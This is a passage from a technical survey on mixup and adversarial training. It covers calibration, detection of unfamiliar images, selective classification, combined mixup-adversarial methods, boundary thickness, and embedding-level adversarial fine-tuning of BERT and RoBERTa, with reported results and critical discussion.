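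An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually raises accuracy but lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. Lower confidence helps if each network is overconfident, but mixup networks may already be underconfident, and averaging then makes them more so. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that mixup consistently worsened the calibration of three kinds of ensemble. It proposes applying mixup only to classes on which the network is currently overconfident.

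Recent results are just as mixed. In the experiments by Bassam and colleagues described earlier, mixup worsened calibration in all four vision transformers. Their own method, which tiles several images and weights their labels by area, gave the lowest calibration error of 16 training configurations on all four, so mixed labels do not always lead to poor calibration. *ADC-RANet* (2026), which studies a classifier that can stop at any of eight exits to save computation, found that mixup substantially narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy at the first and last exits.

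Accuracy and calibration can also change almost independently on corrupted images. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) modifies several mixup methods to protect against worst-case shifts in the data. For one of them, NoisyMix, this cut calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 20.8 to 7.8 percentage points, while accuracy changed by only 0.25 points. The paper also reports that stronger mixing could greatly increase calibration error but had no consistent effect on accuracy under corruption.

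### Hard images and unfamiliar images

A network can be well calibrated on familiar classes and still fail to detect unfamiliar images. One way to detect them is to flag every image for which the network's confidence falls below a threshold. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

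Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested it on ImageNet classes absent from its training data. Mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on these classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% on images of pure Gaussian noise.

Temperature scaling reduced the ERM network's AUROC to 56.2% on the unseen classes and 54.2% on noise. Such large drops are surprising. With two classes, dividing the logits by a constant could not change the AUROC, because it would keep the images in the same order of confidence. The order can change with ten classes, but this result needs confirmation before anyone treats it as a general weakness of temperature scaling.

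Pinto and colleagues got the opposite result for mixup. They used the entropy of the predictions to measure uncertainty, and tested networks on images from other data sets. The table shows AUROC in percent for the networks in the accuracy table. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-O contains objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
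|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 81.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 89.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 83.13 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 55.97 | 55.54 | 57.05 |

Mixup was worse than ERM in every row and in five of six further comparisons with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR. This evidence is broader than that of the earlier study, which used one architecture and one training set. The two results are compatible, since mixup may help detect pure noise but harm the detection of real photographs from other sources.

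Pinto and colleagues attribute the harm to high entropy on nearly all images. A mixup network rarely trains on an unmixed image with its full label, so it learns to give low confidence even on clear, familiar images. If its confidence is spread evenly between 60% and 90% on familiar images and between 50% and 80% on unfamiliar ones, the AUROC is only 78%. An ERM network that is always at least 98% confident on familiar images and at most 95% confident on unfamiliar ones has an AUROC of 100%, even though it is badly overconfident on the unfamiliar images.

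They checked this explanation by blending 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, using 20 mixing weights for each pair. The ERM network's predictions had low entropy along the whole path from one image to the other, while the mixup network's predictions had higher entropy at almost every mixing weight.

### What mixup leaves open beyond the data

Mixup's blended images all lie in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. Their labels therefore specify how uncertain the network should be between training examples, but not outside the hull.

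The two-point classifier from the section on linear models shows what can happen far from the training data. After mixup at $\alpha=1$, it is about 97% confident at its training point $x=1$ and 99.998% confident at $x=3$. Mixup limits the slope, but confidence still increases with distance from the boundary.

A deep network may extrapolate better than this. Thulasidasan and colleagues moved STL-10 images in random directions by increasing amounts. The ERM network's confidence first fell, then quickly rose again as the images moved farther away. The mixup network's confidence declined more gradually, roughly in step with its accuracy. At a very large perturbation, the mixup network still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the ERM network was no better than chance, at 10%. However, random directions are only one way to leave the convex hull, and the SVHN results above show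 that mixup does not perform as well on every kind of unfamiliar image.

### Declining to answer

A confidence threshold can also help a classifier avoid mistakes on familiar classes. In selective classification, the classifier makes a prediction only when its confidence is above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of images that receive a prediction, and should also reduce the error rate on those images.

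This again depends on how the network ranks images, so calibration is not enough. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its correct answers from its mistakes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) evaluates the ranking by averaging the error rate over all levels of coverage and subtracting the lowest average possible at the same accuracy. Without the subtraction, a more accurate network would score better even if its ranking were no better.

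There is less evidence about mixup's effect on selective classification than on calibration. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) cites experiments in which mixup had a negative effect, and calls for more research. Mixup also softens labels, so it may do harm in a similar way to label smoothing. Anyone who uses mixup in a system that passes uncertain cases to a person should therefore test directly how well the model ranks cases by confidence, even if accuracy and calibration have both improved.

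### Adding the clean images back

RegMixup addresses the high entropy on familiar images by adding the ordinary loss to the mixup loss:

$$\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\eta\,\ell(f(\tilde x_i),\tilde y_i)$$

The first term trains the network on a clean image with its full label, and the second on a blend. Pinto and colleagues used $\eta=1$, which weights the two equally, and found that other values made little difference. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with ERM, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

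The extra term also raises the best mixing strength. Ordinary mixup usually works best with a small $\alpha$, about 0.2 according to Pinto and colleagues, because strong mixing makes the training images too different from the test images. In RegMixup, the clean images limit this mismatch, and the best values of $\alpha$ on held-out images were 10 and 20. At $\alpha=10$, about 95% of mixing weights lie between 0.29 and 0.71, so most blends contain a lot of both images.

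These blends don't resemble the original images, and their labels are split almost evenly between two classes. The network therefore learns to make confident predictions on clean images and uncertain ones on heavily mixed images. In the same test with blended pairs, RegMixup's predictions had low entropy near the two original images and high entropy everywhere in between.

RegMixup had a higher AUROC than ERM in all seven rows of the detection table. The largest gain was 9.6 points, for a CIFAR-100 network tested on SVHN. Some of the other gains were tiny, and RegMixup's AUROC of 57% on ImageNet-O is still close to guessing. RegMixup was also more accurate than mixup on every test set in the accuracy table, so its better detection did not reduce accuracy. An ensemble of five ERM networks detected unfamiliar images better in some of these tests, but it needs five times the computation.

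Other changes to mixup can also help networks detect unfamiliar images. *RankMixup* (2023) trains the network to be more confident on less heavily mixed images, without requiring its probabilities to match the mixing weights. It detected unfamiliar images better than other mixup methods in most settings. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) mixes the internal representations of many images at once. This improved accuracy only slightly over other mixup methods, but the network made fewer overconfident mistakes and was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

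### Lowering confidence along adversarial directions

RegMixup creates uncertainty between training images. Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, create it by moving away from each image in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde x=x+s\,\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)$$

The step size $s$ is about ten times as large as in a typical attack, so the new image no longer resembles the original. Adversarial training would still ask for the original label. Their method, RCAD, instead trains the network to be as uncertain as possible at $\tilde x$, by minimising

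$$\ell(f(x),y)-c\,H(f(\tilde x))$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction and $c$ sets the weight of this term. Mixup favours predictions that change steadily from one example to another, whereas RCAD favours predictions that become uncertain far from the data.

The table shows clean accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18, averaged over ten runs.

| Training data | ERM | FGSM training | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
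| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5 | 27.1 | 30.4 |

FGSM training and RCAD use the same gradient but have opposite effects on clean accuracy. Setlur and colleagues also added RCAD to four other methods, including mixup, on six data sets. Accuracy improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of method and data set, and RCAD with mixup did better than mixup alone. RCAD and mixup therefore seem to constrain different parts of the function.

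Setlur and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear classifier that has one useful feature and many noisy ones. In a small training set, some of the noise happens to match the labels, so ERM gives it weight. A large adversarial step moves most examples close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence is already low. The examples that keep high confidence after the step tend to be those whose noise matches the classifier's weights. Raising the entropy of the predictions on these examples shrinks the weights on the noise.

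The step has to be large. After a small step, the useful feature still dominates, so RCAD would reduce the weight on that feature instead. In a simulation with 20 training examples, ERM reached at most 70% test accuracy in the first 100 training steps. Another 100 training steps of RCAD with $s=0.7$ raised it to 100%, whereas $s=0.01$ made the classifier rely more on noise than ERM did.

RCAD also consistently beat ERM on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, by about 25 points on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur. That experiment did not include mixup, so it does not show whether RCAD or mixup handles corruption better. Setlur and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than the detection of unfamiliar images, even though RCAD trains the network to be uncertain far from its data.

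## Training with adversarial examples and mixup together

Adversarial training makes a network robust but usually less accurate on clean images, while mixup usually raises clean accuracy but gives almost no protection against multi-step attacks. Since the two methods also constrain different regions of input space, several groups have combined them, hoping to get both robustness and higher clean accuracy.

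### Mixing before or after the attack

A combined method can mix two images and then attack the result, or attack each image and then mix them. The order matters even when fitting a straight line by least squares. For the points $x=-1$ and $x=1$ with $y=x$, an attack radius of 0.8 and $\alpha=1$, adversarial training alone and mixup alone both give the correct slope of 1.

If the attacker perturbs the blends, the loss for a slope $w$ between 0 and 1 is

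$$\tfrac23(1-w)^2+\tfrac32\,\varepsilon w(1-w)+\varepsilon^2w^2$$

At $\varepsilon=0.8$ this is smallest at $w=0.625$, so combining the two methods flattens the line, although neither changes the slope on its own. Lowering the slope by 0.01 reduces the attack's contribution by 0.008 everywhere. At a training point it also adds 0.01 to the original error, which outweighs the reduction, but at a blend halfway to the centre it adds only 0.005. The slope stays at 1 up to a radius of 0.75.

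If training attacks the examples before mixing them, the mixing only multiplies the adversarial loss by two thirds, and the slope stays at 1 for every attack radius below 1.

Mixing after the attack can also weaken the perturbations. In a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation for one class is the opposite of the worst for the other. An even blend of two attacked examples from different classes therefore contains no perturbation, and a 70:30 blend contains 40% of the original perturbation. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that mixing before the attack worked significantly better on images, which they attribute to this loss of attack strength.

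### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, attack first and mix afterwards. For each batch, their method (IAT) does the following:

1. It mixes pairs of clean images and their labels, and computes the loss on the blends.
2. It attacks each clean image with seven steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255.
3. It mixes pairs of attacked images, along with their original labels, and computes the loss on these blends.
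4. It averages the two losses and updates the weights.

The plain adversarial training in the comparison also averages the losses on clean and attacked examples, so only the mixing differs. The table shows error rates in percent. Robust error is the error under 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255.

| Data and training | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, robust | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust |
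|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ERM | 4.4 | 100.0 | 5.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 3.3 | 99.3 | 4.4 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 12.3 | 54.9 | 14.1 | 61.0 |
| CIFAR-10, IAT | 6.5 | 54.9 | 10.1 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, IAT on hidden layers | 6.5 | 55.2 | 10.3 | 61.8 |
| SVHN, ERM | 3.1 | 98.6 | 3.5 | 98.6 |
| SVHN, mixup | 2.6 | 98.8 | 2.9 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 6.1 | 53.5 | 5.3 | 54.4 |
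| SVHN, IAT | 3.5 | 58.4 | 3.6 | 54.6 |
| SVHN, IAT on hidden layers | 3.4 | 52.8 | 3.6 | 54.1 |

For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, IAT removed about three quarters of the clean error that adversarial training had added, with no change in robust error. On SVHN, however, mixing the inputs raised that network's robust error by 5 points. Mixing hidden layers, as in Manifold Mixup, avoided this increase.

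The strength of the test attack affects how IAT compares with adversarial training. For the wide ResNet on SVHN, IAT on inputs had a lower error than adversarial training under FGSM (22.1% compared with 29.1%) and under seven steps of PGD (45.7% compared with 47.0%). Its error was higher only at 20 steps. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lamb and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps at a radius of 5/255, which gave 45.6% for IAT on inputs and 43.8% for adversarial training.

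These attacks are multi-step, but all are versions of PGD, and AutoAttack might give higher errors. One of Rebuffi and colleagues' networks had 61.0% robust accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 57.6% under all four. A 3.4-point drop could easily change the order of two methods that are one point apart.

Weaker training attacks may also account for some of IAT's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 trained with IAT had a lower error than the adversarially trained one at a test radius of 2/255 (25.6% compared with 28.5%), but a higher error at 10/255 (78.5% compared with 74.7%). Ordinary adversarial training at a smaller radius should produce the same pattern. Lamb and colleagues did not include such a network, so their results do not show whether IAT improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness or only reaches a different point on it.

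### Complexity of the learned features

Lamb and colleagues suggest that adversarial training harms clean accuracy by making a network's features more complex, and that mixing counteracts this. To measure complexity, they froze a trained network and trained a small second network to predict random binary labels for 10,000 examples from its features. Features that retain a lot of detail about individual examples make random labels easier to fit.

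The second network fitted 92% of the labels with features from ERM, 97% with adversarial training, 64% with hidden-layer mixup and 71% with IAT on hidden layers. Random guessing would match 50%. IAT's features were therefore much less complex than those from adversarial training. They were also less complex than ERM's, even though ERM has a lower clean error, so this measure cannot fully explain clean accuracy.

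A test on MNIST measured the soft rank, the sum of a layer's singular values divided by the largest one. It roughly counts the directions in which examples of one class vary. Across the ten digits, it ranged from 2.9 to 3.7 under ERM, from 1.9 to 2.8 under hidden-layer mixup and from 3.9 to 6.8 under PGD training. These results agree with the claim about adversarial training, but the test did not include IAT.

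Finally, they measured the size of the weights in a six-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training increased it in every layer, and IAT prevented or reduced the increase. Weight size alone is a poor measure of complexity, though, because doubling the weights and intercepts of one ReLU layer and halving the weights of the next changes both layers' weight sizes without changing the network's function.

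### When mixing does not help

IAT was meant to recover clean accuracy. Early attempts to raise robust accuracy by mixing were less successful. Rice and colleagues found that mixup gave almost no improvement over early stopping alone.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, trained a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 both by mixing images before attacking them and by attacking them before mixing. The table shows accuracy in percent. The PGD and CW attacks both take 20 steps but use different losses.

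| Training | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 74.9 | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| Attack, then mix | 74.0 | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| Mix, then attack | 62.7 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

Mixing first lowered clean accuracy by 12 points without clearly improving robustness. It appears to help against CW and hurt against PGD, but an attacker can choose the more effective attack, so a network's robust accuracy is at most the lower of its two scores. These limits are 40.6%, 39.9% and 40.9%, which are practically equal.

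### Weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues got a benefit from mixing by also averaging the network's weights over the course of training. After each update, a second copy of the weights moves slightly towards the current ones:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta$$

With $\tau=0.999$, the averaged copy of the weights mostly reflects roughly the last thousand updates, or about ten epochs in their setup. They tested this copy but continued training with the current weights.

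A wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The images were mixed before being attacked, and held-out images were used to decide when to stop training. The tests used two attacks from AutoAttack and a third that targets each wrong class, with 100 to 200 steps and several restarts. This combination gave almost the same results as the full AutoAttack, so these are the most reliable robustness figures on mixing in this section.

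With ordinary random crops, robust accuracy was 53.7% without weight averaging and 54.4% with it. Mixup did worse than crops without averaging, but beat them by about one point with it. CutMix gained much more, with a single network scoring about 52.5% without averaging and 57.5% with it. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the work, notes that these results partly contradict three 2020 papers, including one by Rice and colleagues, that had found no benefit from such augmentation.

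Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. Under robust overfitting, the later networks in a training run are worse than the earlier ones, so including them in the average does harm. Mixup and CutMix kept robust accuracy from falling late in training. Three snapshots from one CutMix run had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

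Two effects of mixing could reconcile most of the results. It makes the training task harder, which lowers the peak robust accuracy of a single network, but it also prevents the later decline in robust accuracy. Early stopping already avoids that decline, so mixing adds little unless averaging can use the extra snapshots.

Network size and mixing strength also matter. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-20 may have been too small to fit attacked blends. In a related test by Rebuffi and colleagues with 500,000 extra images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.1% to 62.1% in their standard network but raised it from 65.9% to 66.6% in a network seven times larger. Mixup worked best at $\alpha=0.2$, where most blends are close to one of the original images, and robust accuracy fell as $\alpha$ increased.

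CutMix, by contrast, worked best with large patches. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that robust networks need the fine local detail that CutMix preserves and mixup blurs. They cite the harm done by other edits, such as inverting an image's colours, which did 5 to 7 points worse than the typical edit. That example is weak evidence because inverting the colours leaves every edge in place.

### Boundary thickness

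In 2020, Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed boundary thickness as a single measure that might explain robustness under both kinds of training. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who measured local Lipschitz constants.) Boundary thickness is the distance over which the network's output shifts from one class to another near the decision boundary, whereas the margin is the distance from an input to that boundary.

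Start with a training image $x_r$ that the network assigns to class $i$, and an adversarial example $x_s$ that it assigns to class $j$. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted probability of $i$ minus that of $j$, and let $x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$ run along the segment between the two images. The thickness between two levels $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{a<g(x(t))<b\}\,dt\right]$$

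The integral is the fraction of the segment where the lead of class $i$ is between $a$ and $b$. Multiplying it by the segment's length gives a distance. Yang and colleagues mostly used $a=0$ and $b=0.75$.

In the two-point classifier from the section on linear models, thickness can change while the margin stays fixed. The boundary is at $x=0$ for every positive slope $w$, so both training points always have a margin of 1. The predicted probability of class 1 exceeds that of the other class by $\tanh(wx/2)$. This difference reaches 0.75 at $x=1.95/w$, so the thickness is $1.95/w$.

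| Training | Slope | Margin | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 22,000 steps | 10 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5, 22,000 steps | 17 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1$ | 3.54 | 1 | 0.55 |

A classifier with a thicker boundary is not necessarily more robust. Of the three classifiers, the one trained with mixup has the thickest boundary and the adversarially trained one has the thinnest, but all three withstand every attack with a radius below 1. Thickness also depends on the scale of the logits, as the local Lipschitz constant does, and halving the logits here doubles the thickness.

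In image networks, however, Yang and colleagues found that thicker boundaries usually went with higher robust accuracy and smaller robust generalisation gaps. They adversarially trained many versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight penalties, cutout and training length. The estimated margin did not distinguish these versions. The experiments did not combine adversarial training with mixup.

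In networks without adversarial training, mixup gave thicker boundaries than ERM and higher accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Yang and colleagues also proved that an ideal mixup solution maximises the thickness of the thinnest band. If the lead falls steadily from 1 to −1 along a segment of length $L$, each band covering a 0.1 change in the lead is $L/20$ thick, and any function that thickens one band must thin another. The proof covers only the segments that mixup trains on, and an attack usually moves an image in other directions.

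### Noisy mixup

To thicken the boundary in more directions, Yang and colleagues sometimes replace one of the two images in a blend with pure noise, a method they call noisy mixup. Noise has its own class, "none", so a blend of 70% cat and 30% noise is labelled 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "none". The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent. The transferred attack uses perturbations computed on another network, while PGD computes them in 20 steps on the tested network itself.

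| Data and training | Clean | Corrupted | Transferred attack | PGD, radius 8/255 | PGD, radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3 | 51.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

Noisy mixup thickened the boundary and raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 5 points. On CIFAR-100 it gained only 1.2 points on corrupted images and lost 6.1 on clean ones. The large gains against transferred attacks mostly disappear when the attacker can use the network's own gradients. Noisy mixup is therefore not a substitute for adversarial training, since its accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255 is 11.7%, far below the 40% to 50% that adversarial training typically reaches on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks could lower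 that accuracy further.

### Mixup as directional adversarial training

In *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) look for a theory that covers both methods. They start from the version of mixup that moves an image towards another, randomly chosen image but keeps the original label. They call this directional adversarial training because adversarial training also keeps the label.

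They prove a general form of the equality, described earlier, between its average loss and that of standard mixup. It holds for any loss that is linear in the label, provided that each ordered pair of examples is as likely as its reverse. If standard mixup draws the mixing weight from a density $p(\lambda)$, the directional version must draw it from

$$\lambda\,\big(p(\lambda)+p(1-\lambda)\big)$$

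As the number of sampled pairs grows, the two observed losses also converge. "Untied" mixup, which lets the label weights be any function of the image weights, covers every directional scheme of this kind.

The equivalence is exact, but the word "adversarial" is misleading. The partner is random and does not depend on the network, so the method does not search for a harmful direction. The CIFAR-10 mixup networks of Lamb and colleagues, with robust errors above 99%, show how much that search matters. Perrault Archambault's thesis (2020), whose main title is also *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, describes the directional scheme as a conceptual contribution rather than a performance improvement, although it reports lower classification error for untied mixup than for mixup.

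### Bounds for the combined loss

Lamb and colleagues extend the bound that links mixup to adversarial loss. They show that the loss on mixed attacked images is approximately an upper bound on the loss under the original attack plus a small extra perturbation. The result relies on a Taylor expansion and requires the network to classify every attacked training image correctly. It applies only to training images, so it does not contradict the rise in robust test error on SVHN.

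The generalisation bound is less informative. It limits how far the test loss can exceed the training loss, and mixup lowers this limit by the size of its penalty terms. But mixup also adds those terms to the training loss, so they cancel, up to sampling error, when one rearranges the bound to limit the test loss itself. Any real improvement must therefore come from a less complex set of functions, and the bound does not show that the set is less complex.

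Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel-convoluted Deep Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, combine mixup with a different kind of local smoothing. They replace the network's output at each input with its average over a small neighbourhood, then train with mixup. This smooths the function in a band around each segment between training points, as well as along the segment. They prove that, under certain conditions, the bound on the error still shrinks at the usual rate as the training data grows. The bound applies to classification of clean inputs, and averaging over a neighbourhood does not limit the worst case within it.

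### A framework of three choices

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), by Hanselle and colleagues, treats the methods as separate parts of one training procedure. The user makes three choices:

- **A reference distribution.** This can be the training data or a modified version, such as mixup's blends.
- **A set of allowed changes** to that distribution, which may be empty.
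- **A rule for choosing among the changes,** such as taking the worst case.

Mixup changes only the reference distribution, while adversarial training keeps the original data and takes the worst case within a set of allowed changes. Combining them means mixing the examples first and then attacking the mixed examples, the order that worked better for Rebuffi and colleagues.

Within this framework, Hanselle and colleagues call a combination of two methods redundant if adjusting the strength of one method alone can reproduce it. In linear least squares, they prove that mixup is redundant when combined with Gaussian input noise or with label smoothing. Their redundancy theorems do not cover mixup combined with adversarial training, but the example at the start of this section suggests that this pair is not redundant. In that example, the two methods together gave a slope of 0.625, whereas adversarial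 training alone gives a slope of 1 at every radius below 1 and 0 at every radius above it.

Hanselle and colleagues searched over combinations of mixup, input noise, worst-case perturbations, label changes and reweighted examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted images. When they chose the settings using other types of corruption, the best single method had an error of 16.7% and the best combination 14.8%. When they chose the settings using only clean images, the errors were 24.4% and 24.0% respectively. Combining more than three methods did not improve performance further. These tests did not include adversarial attacks, so they do not show whether the combinations also improve adversarial robustness.

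## Perturbing and mixing the internal representations of language models

Adversarial training and mixup do not apply directly to text, because a word cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, and no word lies 70% of the way from "dog" to "cat". Researchers instead perturb or average the vectors that a language model uses to represent text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each layer then computes a new set of vectors, the hidden activations, from the previous set.

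Perturbed word embeddings rarely correspond to any text. If the nearest word to "good" is at a distance of 1 and perturbations are limited to a radius of 0.1, no perturbation of "good" can produce another word. Because an attacker who can only type text cannot produce the perturbed vectors, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, proposed their method only as a way to regularise a classifier.

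### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to classify reviews and articles. Besides ordinary adversarial training on the embeddings, they used virtual adversarial training, which adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\mid x)\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid x+r)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of embeddings, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty compares the network's output with its own output at a nearby point, as the second term of TRADES does. It needs no label, so training can also use unlabelled text. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at $r=0$, so the gradient there gives no direction for the search. The method therefore computes the gradient at a tiny random displacement and moves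 a distance $\varepsilon$ in the gradient's direction.

During training, a network could make its embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed size would hardly matter. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

The table shows test error in percent. IMDB has 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled film reviews for training, DBpedia has 560,000 labelled Wikipedia pages, and Rotten Tomatoes has about 9,600 labelled snippets of film reviews.

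| Training | IMDB | DBpedia | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 | 0.90 | 17.9 |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20 | 0.85 | – |
| Random noise, all texts | 6.78 | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 0.79 | 16.8 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 0.76 | 19.1 |

On IMDB, training with random noise on the same unlabelled reviews gave about two fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training, so the rest of the gain seems to depend on searching for an adversarial direction. On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training did worse than the baseline. Its unlabelled data for that task included 7.9 million Amazon reviews, and Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on these reviews outweighed the loss on the few labelled snippets.

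### FreeLB and SMART

In 2019, two groups applied this idea to BERT and RoBERTa, transformers that first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text and then go through fine-tuning on a particular task. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, reduced the waste in PGD training. The backward pass in each attack step can also supply a gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB averages these gradients over all $K$ steps, so it approximately minimises

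$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_{i,t}),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\delta_{i,t}$ is the perturbation of example $i$ after $t$ steps.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead added a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda_s\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i),f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

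For classification, $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. A second term penalises the model when its outputs on the training data move far from those produced by a running average of its recent weights. This keeps each update small and helps preserve what the model learned before fine-tuning.

Both groups ran their tests on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. In RTE and MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In CoLA it must decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2 whether a review is positive. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation multiplied by 100.

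| Task and training examples | BERT | BERT, SMART | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, FreeLB | RoBERTa, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, 2,500 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| CoLA, 8,500 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2, 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| MNLI, 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

Clean scores rose on every task, whereas adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers by several points. The largest gains came on the smallest tasks. Stronger models gained less overall. FreeLB raised the GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT, but only from 88.5 to 88.8 for a RoBERTa ensemble.

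Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, starting from a BERT model already trained on several language tasks. On SNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, SMART added 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, and 0.1 with all 549,367. On SciTail, a smaller data set of science questions, the gain was between 0.2 and 0.4 points at every training size.

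### Why clean accuracy rose

Both groups attribute the gains to smoothness, which Zhu and colleagues measured. For each held-out example, they ran a 2,000-step attack that perturbed the embeddings within a small ball, and recorded the largest rise in loss. The table gives the median rise, in units of 0.0001, followed by the task score of the same RoBERTa models. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

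| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.1; 86.7 | 6.1; 69.9 | 102; 91.7 |
| PGD | 4.7; 87.4 | 128; 70.8 | 57; 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 3.0; 89.2 | 1.4; 71.4 | 36; 91.2 |

FreeLB gave the smallest rise in loss on all three tasks. These results match the task scores only for RTE, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' conclusion. On CoLA, the loss rose 21 times as much for the PGD model as for the ERM model, yet the PGD model scored higher. On MRPC, both adversarially trained models were smoother than the ERM model but scored slightly lower.

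A different explanation is that fine-tuning damages useful features from pre-training, and that these penalties limit the damage. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the adversarial search with random noise and matched or exceeded earlier methods of this kind on a range of tasks, with much less computation. That is hard to explain if the penalties work because they use the worst-case direction. SMART's results on RTE also fit this explanation, since BERT scored 63.5 with ordinary fine-tuning, 71.2 with full SMART and 70.8 with SMART without its smoothness penalty. On MNLI, however, removing the smoothness penalty lost 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained, so smoothness may matter more when there is enough data.

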